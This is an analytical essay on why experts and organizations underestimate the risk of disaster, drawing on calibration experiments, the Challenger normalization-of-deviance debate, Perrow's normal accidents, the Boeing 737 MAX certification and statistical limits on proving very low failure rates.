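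Mary-Ellen Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke published the results in 1976, and *The reliability of the geotechnical enterprise* (Christian, 2007) describes them. The embankment failed after 18.7 feet of new fill. The experts' best estimates averaged 15.6 feet, an error of only about 5 percent in the total height. But none of the seven ranges contained 18.7 feet, and only three experts had it between the minimum and maximum they thought possible. If the ranges had been well calibrated and the misses independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128. The result is weaker evidence than that figure suggests, because all seven experts were judging the same clay and their misses were surely not independent. Twenty-six members of the audience also made estimates, with much less time to prepare, and 16 of their ranges contained the answer. Christian does not know why they did better.

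Physicists have also been overconfident about their own measurements. In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared past estimates of constants such as the speed of light with the values accepted later, and found that the physicists' stated margins of error were generally too small. In 1941, for example, Raymond Birge recommended a speed of light of 299,776 kilometers per second, give or take 4. The true value is about 16 kilometers per second higher, a difference of four times his stated margin.

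Most of the evidence comes from simpler tasks. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed experiments in which people gave ranges meant to contain the true value 98 percent of the time. Typically, 20 to 50 percent of the true values fell outside these ranges. The table combines some of the paper's figures with those from the embankment.

| Who judged what | Should fall outside the range | Did fall outside |
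|---|---|---|
| 31 people forecasting figures such as the consumer price index, with past data supplied | 2 percent | 42 percent |
| Students naming the limits of a range | 2 percent | 34 percent |
| Students giving the probability that a quantity exceeds a stated value | 2 percent | 5 percent |
| Weather forecasters, tomorrow's high temperature (two experiments) | 25 percent | 27 and 21 percent |
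| Weather forecasters, up to five days ahead | 2 percent | 30 percent |
| Seven experts, the embankment | 50 percent | 100 percent |
| The audience, the embankment | 50 percent | 38 percent |

On 11 of their 14 questions, the people in the first row would have had no misses if they had simply used the lowest and highest past values as limits. The next two rows come from one experiment and suggest that the form of the question matters a great deal. Students did badly when they had to name a value that a quantity had only a 1 percent chance of exceeding. They did far better when the experimenter named the value, such as a Canadian population of 25 million, and asked how likely the true figure was to exceed it.

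If errors follow a bell curve, a range that was meant to contain 98 percent of values but contains only 50 to 80 percent should have been 1.8 to 3.4 times as wide. That may not sound serious, but it can have an enormous effect on a calculated chance of failure. Christian describes the usual calculation for a structure, which compares its strength *R* with the load on it, *Q*:

*β* = (mean of *R* − mean of *Q*) / *σ*

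Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the margin between strength and load, and the chance of failure is the share of a bell curve more than *β* standard deviations below its average. Suppose the expected strength is 100, the expected load is 60 and *σ* is estimated at 10. Then *β* is 4, and the chance of failure is about 1 in 32,000. If *σ* is actually 20, *β* is 2 and the chance is 1 in 44, about 700 times higher.

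Narrow ranges can therefore explain errors of much more than a factor of 10, but only where someone calculated the probability from those ranges. Nobody calculated NASA's 1 in 100,000 that way. Engineers can also offset the error by assuming a low strength, as the embankment experts did on average, intentionally or not. The clay held more than they expected.

Lichtenstein and colleagues worried about a similar effect in WASH-1400, citing a critique by Robert Weatherwax, apparently the analyst who later put the shuttle's risk at 1 in 35. The reactor study gave each failure rate as a range meant to hold 90 percent of the probability. If every range was too narrow, the errors would compound. Suppose a range extends a factor of 5 either side of the median but should have been 1.8 times as wide on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 18 either side. Under the lognormal distribution the study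 used, widening the range this much leaves the median unchanged but roughly triples the mean. In an accident sequence that multiplies two such rates, the true mean would be about nine times the calculated one.

### Very small probabilities

People do even worse when they state very small probabilities directly. In 1977 Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to choose between two answers to a factual question and give the odds that they were right. When participants gave odds of a million to one, they were wrong roughly 1 time in 20, about 50,000 times as often as those odds implied. Most of those who were offered a bet based on their odds accepted it.

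This is the only experimental error comparable in size to that of NASA's managers, who were wrong by a factor of thousands. It should be discounted somewhat, because a few questions with surprising answers can mislead nearly everyone who takes a quiz. But something similar can happen in engineering. A person who is certain for a bad reason cannot tell a chance of 1 in 100 from 1 in a million by introspection.

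People sometimes overestimate small probabilities. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reviews research in which participants overestimated how many people die of rare causes such as botulism. However, those causes appear in the news, unlike an accident that has never happened.

In a lecture on engineering judgment printed in *27th Spencer J. Buchanan Lecture* (2019), the geotechnical engineer Gregory Baecher advises never asking experts for the probability of a rare event. He says it is usually better to ask them for the inputs to a model. This avoids the million-to-one problem, though the strength calculation above shows how much an overconfident input can still distort the estimate.

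### Missing branches

A fault tree can also be wrong because it omits causes, and in 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice the omissions. Their tree showed why a car might fail to start. It had six branches for specific causes, such as the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for "all other problems". One group saw the full tree and divided 100 imagined failures among the branches. Another group saw a tree without branches for the starting system, the ignition or vandalism, so those failures belonged under "all other problems".

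People who saw the full tree assigned about 8 failures in 100 to "all other problems" and 39 to the three branches that the second group never saw. The second group should therefore have put about 47 under "all other problems", but it put only 14 there. Experienced car mechanics did better than laypeople but still raised the figure only about half as much as they should have. Splitting one branch into two also made people judge it more important.

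*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* confirms that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust enough. The cause of this bias is disputed. Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued in 1988 that people move some of the missing causes to the remaining branches, for instance by counting an ignition fault as a battery fault, rather than simply forgetting them. This would make the mechanics look better, but it would not help a risk analyst. The mechanics were dividing a fixed total of 100 failures, whereas a scenario omitted from a risk assessment is also missing from the total.

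An analyst who left out the three branches would have missed 39 percent of the failures, so the true total would have been only 1.6 times the calculated one. For a tenfold error, the missing branches would have to account for nine tenths of the risk. The mechanics' performance suggests that reviewers could overlook a gap that large, but the experiment does not show that omissions usually cause tenfold errors. Accident records are needed to estimate how much real assessments omit.

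The task differs from real risk assessment in ways that could make missing causes either easier or harder to notice. Mechanics often see cars that won't start, which should help them remember the missing causes, and nobody has that kind of experience with core melts. But the participants spent minutes on the task, while a team doing a large risk assessment has years, checklists and outside reviewers.

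### Near misses

The O-ring erosion before Challenger was a near miss, but NASA came to see it as reassuring. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested whether people generally react this way. In one study, students, NASA staff and contractors read about a project manager who, under time pressure, had skipped a review and not looked into a possible design flaw in an uncrewed spacecraft. In one version, the mission went well. In another, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft could keep sending data because it happened to be at a good angle to the sun. In a third, the angle happened to be bad and the mission was lost.

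The manager had made the same decisions each time, but participants judged him about as favorably after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free mission, and much less favorably after the loss. In another study, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive through a dust storm. Those who knew the rover had come through earlier storms were more willing to take the risk.

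A person who survives a danger can reasonably worry slightly less about it. Suppose someone thinks a storm is equally likely to have a 1 in 10 or a 1 in 100 chance of wrecking the rover, so their average estimate of the risk is 5.5 percent. After the rover gets through one storm safely, the estimate should fall to 5.3 percent, a change that would almost never justify a different decision. If the rover came through with unexpected damage, the estimate should usually rise.

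In a later paper, Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that how people respond to a near miss depends on how they see it (quoted in Schneier, 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*). People took more risk when they saw it as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when the description led them to see it as a disaster that almost happened. The researchers found this with hurricanes and deepwater drilling, and among people with different amounts of experience of the hazard.

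BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of anomalies on NASA's uncrewed flights from 1989 to 2010, which found that the agency was more likely to recognize near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. This is only a correlation, and other things at NASA also changed over those two decades.

The near-miss experiments measured choices and ratings, not stated probabilities, so they cannot show that a near miss makes anyone's estimate ten times too low. They also cannot explain the origin of NASA's figure of 1 in 100,000, because the agency's chief engineer traced it to a design objective. They are more useful for explaining why people keep a low estimate after evidence against it has appeared.

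### Several teams, one system

Another way to test risk analysis is to give the same problem to several teams. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) reviews four such exercises that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran on nuclear plants. They covered system reliability, common-cause failures, human error and accident sequences. In the second, ten teams analyzed the backup feedwater system of the Grohnde reactor in Germany (*European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*). Fifteen teams from eleven countries took part in the third, according to *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (Poucet, 1988).

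The first exercise best shows where disagreements come from. According to Roger Cooke's book *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), the teams' estimates for one feedwater system differed more than tenfold when each team built its own fault tree. The estimates were closer when every team used the same tree, and nearly matched when they also used the same failure data. The teams therefore disagreed about what could fail, how failures were linked and how often parts broke, not about the arithmetic.

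These exercises had no known correct answer, so even agreement between teams would not prove them right. In 1997, Barry Kirwan and colleagues tested estimates of human error against recorded rates. They asked 30 British practitioners to estimate error rates for 30 tasks, using one of three standard methods. About 72 percent of the estimates were within a factor of 10 of the recorded rate, and 38 percent were within a factor of 3.

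Even trained analysts using an accepted method commonly get a single input wrong by a factor of 10. These errors don't necessarily make the total too low, because some estimates are too high and others too low. But anyone who commissions only one analysis can't tell how much other analysts' results would differ.

### Whether the findings apply to professionals

The most common objection is that general-knowledge quizzes are weak evidence about professionals at work. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues argued in 1991 that quiz writers favor questions with surprising answers. When the researchers drew pairs of German cities at random and asked people which was larger, the overconfidence practically disappeared. Peter Juslin and colleagues later chose questions at random too but asked for ranges, and the ranges were still much too narrow. The objection is therefore strong against studies in which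 people choose between two answers, but much weaker against the findings about ranges, because geotechnical engineers and physicists also gave ranges that were too narrow.

Weather forecasters are the usual counterexample to expert overconfidence. They state probabilities every day and soon see the result, and their ranges for the next day's temperature were almost perfectly calibrated. But in the experiment that asked them for forecasts up to five days ahead in an unfamiliar format, 30 percent of outcomes fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2 percent. Practice may improve only the kinds of forecast a person makes regularly.

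In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions each, with detailed feedback. Their calibration improved considerably, and nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions got similar results. Training also modestly improved calibration on several related tasks, but not on two others. About a third of the participants had seemed well calibrated on some tasks before training.

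Other attempts at training helped less. In one series that Lichtenstein and colleagues review, at least 30 percent of answers still fell outside the ranges after feedback, compared with 38 to 48 percent before. In another, 32 graduate students ran a simulated factory for 17 "days" without improving. Their forecasts missed 32 percent of the time three days ahead, but only 7 percent one day ahead, when they knew much more. The review's 1981 edition, excerpted in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), concludes that training helps only to a limited extent and that overconfidence grows as tasks get harder.

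In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) suggest that training people to be calibrated may be misplaced effort. Even a perfectly consistent forecaster, they argue, should expect to be calibrated only if he learns each outcome before the next forecast or regards the events as independent. Risk analysts rarely meet either condition, because the accidents they are estimating may not happen in their lifetimes and the same flawed assumption can affect hundreds of their estimates. They can get prompt feedback on how often pumps fail and valves stick, which is probably one reason WASH-1400's failure rates for individual systems held up better than its account of how systems fail together.

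## Studies of how organizations come to accept low estimates

Experiments on judgment mostly test one person at a time, for minutes or hours. The belief that the shuttle's booster joints were safe enough to fly lasted for years, despite formal reviews by people whose job was to find faults. Researchers disagree about how organizations come to hold such beliefs, and the right remedy depends on the explanation. Penalties might deter managers who knowingly take a large risk, but would do little to deter those who sincerely think the risk is small.

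### Normalization of deviance

The best-known explanation comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who reexamined the Challenger evidence. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she first expected to find misconduct. She reconstructed every decision about the boosters from 1977 to the launch, using interviews and more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents, including 9,000 pages of legal depositions. She published the study as a book in 1996 and summarized it two years later.

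*Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) describes how shuttle engineers repeatedly came to accept damage to the booster O-rings. When a booster came back with unexpected damage, they treated it as an increased risk, looked for a cause, and ran tests and calculations. They concluded that the joint could tolerate the damage and classed it as an "acceptable risk". After the shuttle flew safely, they judged the next damage against the new limit. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which an organization comes to treat a departure from its own standards as normal because nothing bad has followed. In this case the standard was the design, which allowed no O-ring damage. The engineers and managers followed NASA's procedures for accepting a risk, and Vaughan found that actions the Rogers Commission had criticized as rule violations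 were within the rules.

NASA's reviews were supposed to catch such mistakes. Before each flight, the group responsible for the boosters presented its assessment to several levels of reviewers, who questioned it aggressively. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, and the reviewers could challenge only what the group showed them, so their approvals all depended on the same analysis.

Pressure to launch affected decisions less directly than most accounts suggest. NASA had won approval for the shuttle by promising Congress frequent flights that would largely pay for themselves. Vaughan argues that this promise affected what engineers and managers considered reasonable before they consciously weighed their options. They had doubts about the booster joints, but did not think these justified stopping flights for long tests.

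She uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way specialization, distance and hierarchy keep information from people who need it, even when nobody is hiding anything. On the night before the launch, 34 people at three sites discussed the cold by telephone. While Thiokol was off the line, nobody at the other sites could tell that its engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people there expected the launch to be called off.

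*The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (Allinson 1998), a philosopher's hostile review of Vaughan's book, reports that NASA's risk assessors first chose a verbal rating and then converted it into a number. "Frequent" became 1 in 100, "reasonably probable" 1 in 1,000, "occasional" 1 in 10,000 and "remote" 1 in 100,000. An assessor who rated an accident "remote" would therefore produce the managers' famous figure of 1 in 100,000 without any calculation. This may be why the same figure appeared for the boosters, the engines and the whole shuttle.

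### Whether the managers knowingly gambled

The rival view is that managers understood the danger and put the schedule first. Vaughan calls this the "amoral calculator" explanation. Thiokol did have money at stake. Its $800 million contract was up for renewal and carried a $10 million penalty for a delay caused by the boosters, according to Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026). During the private discussion, Thiokol's senior vice president, Jerry Mason, told the head of engineering, Bob Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

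Given these sums, a deliberate gamble looks unwise. If a disaster had cost the company only the contract, launching to avoid the penalty would have made financial sense only if the chance of disaster was below 1 in 80. The later statistical analysis put it at 13 percent or more. A purely selfish company would have waited if it believed its engineers, unless it thought that a delay would also endanger the renewal. The gambling explanation therefore also requires that managers underestimated the risk, or cared more about an angry customer that night than about their company's future.

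Some of the engineers who had warned against launching judged their managers harshly. Boisjoly later called the decision "irresponsible" and campaigned against unethical decision-making in industry and government. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the launch recommendation. *O-rings and production pressure* (2019), a discussion of McDonald's memoir, concludes from it that executives at both organizations put business ahead of safety. It also quotes Vaughan's reply that neither McDonald nor Boisjoly had accused anyone of knowingly breaking safety rules or risking lives to keep to the schedule. Boisjoly helped teach Vaughan the technical background, according to Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*.

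Brian Russell, another Thiokol engineer on the call, supports parts of both accounts. He told Michigan Public that NASA had asked for the impossible, because nobody could prove that the O-rings would fail. But he said the engineers' data were not "rock-solid", because gas had leaked past a ring on a warm day too. He regrets not telling NASA that he still disagreed.

Vaughan's account is weakest on how alarmed people were. She writes that most launches had no booster anomalies and that all but one of the contractor's engineers left the call expecting more damage, not a catastrophe. But *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) cites a count by the management researchers William Starbuck and Frances Milliken that found O-ring erosion on 14 of the 24 earlier flights, including 9 of the last 10. The count probably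 includes joints at the rocket nozzle as well as those between the casing segments. Damage that frequent is hard to describe as isolated surprises. The engineer Robert Ebeling's daughter also remembers him saying on the morning of the launch that everyone would die, and Michigan Public reports that a few others expected an explosion at ignition. These recollections date from after the accident, but Boisjoly had written of a possible "catastrophe of the highest order" six months before it.

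The sociologist Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, found most of Vaughan's argument persuasive but objected that following rules does not prove good faith, since people can use a procedure to cover a decision they know to be wrong. He also noted that she had relatively little access to events inside Thiokol, where the engineers may have been more worried than the surviving record shows. Allinson goes much further and rejects the word "mistake", because NASA chose a booster design that had ranked last of four for engineering, flew without an escape system and told the crew nothing about the engineers' objections. He thinks managers should have broken the reporting rules if the rules let them keep quiet.

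Allinson's case is mainly about blame, and people can be to blame for a belief they sincerely hold. The best evidence that the managers knowingly gambled would be a document from before the launch in which someone who approved it admitted that a disaster was likely. The large archive contains no such document, which supports Vaughan, but only moderately, because few people would write such a thing down. Her explanation is well supported for the years of gradual acceptance, but less so for the final night, when managers overruled their engineers' recommendation against launching.

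### Normal accidents and the high-reliability reply

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow gave an explanation that depends much less on anyone's beliefs. He argued that some systems must occasionally fail disastrously because of how their parts are connected. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* explains the two properties he had in mind. "Interactive complexity" means that parts affect one another in many ways, some of them unexpected. "Tight coupling" means that trouble in one part quickly spreads to others. A post office is complex in some ways, but it can let the mail pile up while someone fixes a problem. A reactor keeps producing heat, so its operators may have to act before they understand what is happening.

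Perrow also thought that the usual remedies conflict. Tightly coupled systems need central control and drilled responses, but people on the spot must be free to improvise when parts of the system interact unexpectedly. Extra safety devices help with the failures their designers foresaw but add new connections that can fail in unforeseen ways. If he is right, even competent analysts will omit scenarios from every risk assessment of such a system.

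Perrow's theory of normal accidents covers fewer disasters than its reputation suggests. He distinguished accidents caused by unexpected interactions from those caused by the failure of a part, and thought the second kind much more common. Allinson points out that Perrow did not class Challenger as a normal accident. Engineers had known for years about the part that failed. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, call it a misconception that disasters such as Challenger, Chernobyl and Fukushima were unforeseeable. They argue that people knew of the hazards but did not act, for organizational, political and economic reasons.

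A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts replied to Perrow by studying organizations that ran dangerous systems with very few serious accidents. They spent long periods on American aircraft carriers, in air traffic control centers and at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. On the carriers, they found that routine work followed a strict hierarchy, but at busy or dangerous moments junior sailors with the right knowledge could make decisions and anyone could stop a landing. Crews trained constantly, checked one another's work and rewarded people for reporting errors. In one often-repeated story, a sailor admitted losing a tool on the flight deck, the ship diverted its aircraft to bases on land until the crew found it, and the commander praised the sailor the next day.

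These findings show that organizations can combine central control with local initiative, which Perrow had thought nearly impossible. But the researchers selected organizations with good records, which can be partly luck, so the findings do not show that such organizations can keep the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in a million. Nancy Leveson and colleagues, who study the safety of engineered systems, also objected that a carrier in peacetime and a control center are less tightly coupled than a reactor, because the carrier can suspend flying and the center can slow traffic.

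The political scientist Scott Sagan tried to test the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose the American nuclear arsenal, which had never had an accidental nuclear explosion and so seemed to support the high-reliability view, but he found a long series of near misses in the records. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder on the fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. The alarm system, a safeguard, then created a danger when the wrong alarm sounded at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots prepared to take off in nuclear-armed interceptors until an officer stopped them.

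Sagan concluded that the evidence favored Perrow. But the arsenal's safeguards prevented an accidental explosion each time, so a defender of high reliability theory could read the same record as a success. Perrow's claim is also hard to refute, because he held that a disaster must happen eventually but gave no rate, so decades without one are consistent with his theory.

### Confidence from success

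In 1988, Starbuck and Milliken offered a simpler account of the Challenger disaster. They thought that each successful flight made managers more confident, and that confident managers cut precautions that seemed unnecessary. They called this "fine-tuning the odds until something breaks". Success can mean that the system is reliable without its safety margin or that the margin is preventing failures. An organization that assumes the system is reliable and cuts the margin will keep succeeding for a while, which seems to justify the next cut.

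Sedlar and colleagues quote a NASA booster manager who reasoned this way. He said that because NASA expected and accepted erosion, it was "no longer considered an anomaly" that engineers had to fix before flying again. The review also describes work by Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and others, who found that shuttle anomaly reports were most numerous on early missions and fell in the years before each of the two accidents. The researchers think crews and engineers had stopped reporting familiar problems. But engineers also fixed many faults over those years, so the decline alone is not proof of growing complacency. Foam loss is clearer evidence of it, because NASA downgraded the problem while it was still happening.

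### Documents and numbers for an audience

Some low estimates may have been meant to reassure people rather than to guide decisions. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for cleaning up a huge oil spill in Alaska, evacuating Long Island after a reactor accident, and protecting Americans in a nuclear war. He called these plans "fantasy documents". Nobody had experience of such events, so the planners treated them as larger versions of familiar ones, such as small spills or evacuations before hurricanes. The plans mainly served to persuade regulators and the public that someone was in control.

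BP's response plan for the Gulf of Mexico fits Clarke's description well. It listed walruses, which do not live in the Gulf, among the local wildlife at risk, and it named as an adviser a scientist who had died four years before BP filed it. A company that expected to use the plan would surely have noticed these errors. Clarke did not claim that planners were lying. Organizations can come to believe their own reassurances, and a plan written to satisfy a regulator may then discourage people from preparing properly. His idea would apply poorly to an organization that rehearsed its plan at full scale and changed its operations when the rehearsal failed.

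Another sociologist, John Downer, asks why regulators accept precise numbers that no one can check. American aviation rules, for example, require any failure that would destroy an airliner to be extremely unlikely, which engineers usually express as less than once in a billion flight hours. Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* (2023) that regulators need such figures because courts, legislators and the public expect decisions based on objective standards. A regulator who admitted to relying on the judgment of the manufacturer's engineers would struggle to defend a decision. He thinks airliners are very safe because manufacturers change designs slowly and learn from millions of flights, not because anyone has verified the calculation.

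In a 2014 paper on Fukushima, Downer described how defenders of nuclear risk assessment protected its credibility after the accident. They said that the calculations had never covered a tsunami that large, that the failure was peculiar to Japan, that the operator had not followed good practice, or that engineers had since fixed the problem. Each of these claims can be true, and several partly were. But with all four available, people can stay confident in the method after almost any accident. Regulators do not always defend their estimates, and the NRC publicly withdrew its support for the Reactor Safety Study's overall risk estimate even before Three Mile Island.

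### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is a good test of these ideas because its two crashes left a detailed record of what Boeing and its regulator had estimated before the first crash and between the two. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a faulty sensor misreported the angle of the wing to the airflow. This caused new software, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

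*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) traces MCAS to competition from Airbus. Boeing modified the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, which was quicker and spared airlines the cost of simulator training for their pilots. The new engines changed how the plane handled, and MCAS was supposed to compensate. It began as a minor system for rare maneuvers. Boeing later let it act at lower speeds and move the tail 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, and left it dependent on a single sensor.

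Under the guidance of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the severity of a failure determines how rare it must be.

| Hazard rating | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion flight hours |

Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS as "major" in normal flight and "hazardous" in extreme maneuvers. Rating it "catastrophic" would have made the requirement in normal flight 10,000 times stricter, which a design with one sensor could not have met. Boeing based its ratings on the assumption that pilots would recognize and correct the problem within seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail without simulating the sensor failure that would cause the movement. The test pilots therefore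 did not face the shaking control column and the conflicting speed and altitude warnings that the real failure produced. The House transportation committee reported in 2020 that, in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond and had judged the result catastrophic.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault, and Boeing began work on new software. In December 2018, FAA analysts calculated that without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or one every two or three years, assuming 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 to 45 years. The FAA did not ground the plane until three days after the second crash, when many other countries' regulators had already done so.

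An alarming estimate does not necessarily change a decision. The FAA's choice is easier to understand when the estimate is applied to the short period involved. Only about 350 of the aircraft were flying that winter, so at the calculated rate, the chance of another crash in the three months before the second one was about 1 percent. Officials expected a fix within months and may have thought this risk tolerable for a short time, although it is high for a single known fault in a new airliner.

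The estimate was also far too low. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said it assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly within 10 seconds. Three flights are known to have had the fault, and two of them crashed. The other, by the same Lion Air plane the day before its crash, landed safely after an off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped the crew. If only 1 crew in 100 failed, the chance of two or more crashes in three such flights would have been about 1 in 3,400. Only the Ethiopian crew had the FAA's instructions. The analysts had kept a milder version of the assumption behind Boeing's original rating, even after a crash cast doubt on it.

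Parts of this record fit normalization of deviance. Barkett and colleagues note that each time Boeing changed MCAS, it assessed the change as acceptable, and that Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. The House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists, though the best-documented disputes concerned rudder cables and lightning protection, not MCAS. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing also cited a similar system's good record on a military tanker, but the tanker's version compared two sensors.

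Other parts of the Boeing case look more deliberate. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training, so Boeing had a strong reason to make MCAS seem unimportant. In a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the system. A jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial. Both men may have thought the plane was safe, even if they concealed the system's scope to avoid a training requirement. The case shows that sincere underestimation and deliberate deception can occur in the same program, so evidence of one does not rule out the other.

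Perrow's theory fits this case less well. The failure of one sensor is an obvious fault to consider, and engineers could have found its effects by simulating it properly. Confusing alarms made the pilots' task harder, as at Three Mile Island, but the dangerous interaction involved only a few parts, which Boeing had connected on purpose.

### Hindsight and missing comparisons

All of these explanations are vulnerable to hindsight bias, because researchers usually start with a disaster and look backward for warnings, and people who know an outcome tend to think it was easier to predict. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked participants whether a city should have paid for a precaution against flooding. Both groups had the same information about the risk, but 24 percent of those who did not know whether a flood would occur favored the precaution, while 57 percent of those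 who knew that one had occurred found the city negligent for not taking it.

Vaughan reduced this problem by relying on documents written before the accident, and *O-rings and production pressure* similarly defends the engineers, who had been studying the joint for at least a year. Such records prove that a warning existed, but they can't show how it compared with all the other warnings managers received that were not followed by an accident.

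Case studies of disasters can show how often a warning was ignored beforehand, but not how often one was ignored on comparable projects that never had a disaster. Both figures are needed to judge how much an ignored warning should raise the odds of disaster. If investigators find one before 95 percent of disasters, and 80 percent of comparable projects without a disaster also ignored one, finding an ignored warning should raise the odds only about 1.2 times. If just 10 percent of those projects did, it should raise the odds nearly tenfold. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their cases for the quality of the records, and that the cases show how these processes work but not how often they end in failure.

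The theories can also explain the same event in different ways. Perrow treated Three Mile Island as the model of a normal accident. Barkett and colleagues see normalization of deviance in the operators' habit of working around minor faults. The unheeded warning from the Davis-Besse plant could also be an example of structural secrecy.

Combining many case studies does not remove these problems. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases for terms such as "normalization of deviance" and included 33 studies in their review, 14 from healthcare and the rest from industries including oil and gas, chemicals, rail and aviation. Production pressure was among the most common themes. Barkett and colleagues cite the review as consistent evidence of these processes in every sector examined, but it cannot support that claim. The search excluded studies that never used the terms, so the sample could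 hardly have shown that the process was absent. Most of the studies were conceptual or used secondhand data. One person coded them all, no one formally assessed their quality, and Sedlar and colleagues call their own model "preliminary and untested". Growing used to danger, the part of the process most relevant to low estimates, appeared in only 16 of the 33 studies.

Research that includes successes as well as failures provides better evidence. In 2010 Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai analyzed the records of organizations around the world that launched rockets into orbit. Past failures reduced an organization's later failure rate more than past successes did, and large failures reduced it more than small ones. This supports Starbuck and Milliken's view that organizations learn poorly from success. It does not confirm their stronger claim that success makes the next failure more likely. The study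 also counted launches, not forecasts, so it cannot show whether organizations with long runs of success had lowered their estimates of the risk.

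## Theoretical limits on proving that a disaster is very unlikely

Even an honest organization whose managers listened to its engineers would have trouble proving that a disaster was very unlikely. Years without an accident are weak evidence about very rare events. A calculation can justify a much lower estimate than any accident record could, but only if the reasoning behind it is sound.

### What a clean record can show

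The 3/*T* limit for reactors without core melts is a case of the rule of three in statistics. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance of failure is close to 3/*n*, provided *n* is more than about 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths in a series of operations. After 100 operations without a death, a surgeon can rule out only death rates above 3 percent with 95 percent confidence.

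The 24 safe shuttle flights before Challenger's last could rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a risk above about 12 percent per flight, or roughly 1 in 8. Supporting the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 in the same way would have taken about 300,000 flights without a loss, or more than 800 years of daily launches.

The rule of three gives an upper bound rather than a best estimate, and that bound can be far too pessimistic for someone who knows more about the risk. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent for medical scans that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, which gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent. The older agent caused such reactions in 0.15 percent of patients. If doctors expect the new agent to be about as safe, and are 95 percent sure that its risk is less than five times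 the old one's, the bound falls to 0.11 percent.

They also show how a cautious bound can make a danger look smaller. A newborn tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-alarm rate gives a 1.8 percent chance that the baby had the disorder, about a third of the 5.3 percent given by their best estimate of that rate.

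Winkler and his colleagues are right that prior knowledge should count, but people can disagree about what they knew. Suppose one person treats the booster record as equivalent to 1 loss in 25 shuttle flights. After 24 safe flights, that person's estimate falls to 1 in 49. Someone who treats the managers' figure as 1 loss in 100,000 flights ends at 1 in 100,024. The safe flights nearly halved the first estimate and left the second almost unchanged, so they could not have settled the disagreement.

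### Testing software for very high reliability

The gap between required and testable reliability is especially wide for aircraft software, which should fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. This requirement is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a system would have about a 1 in 10 chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an airliner has many such systems.

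They then worked out how much a test without failures can show. For someone with no prior opinion about a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has even odds of lasting another 1,000. Establishing even odds that it will last a billion hours would take a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. Someone who could test for only 1,000 hours but wanted even odds of the program lasting a million would have to believe in roughly those odds before the test began.

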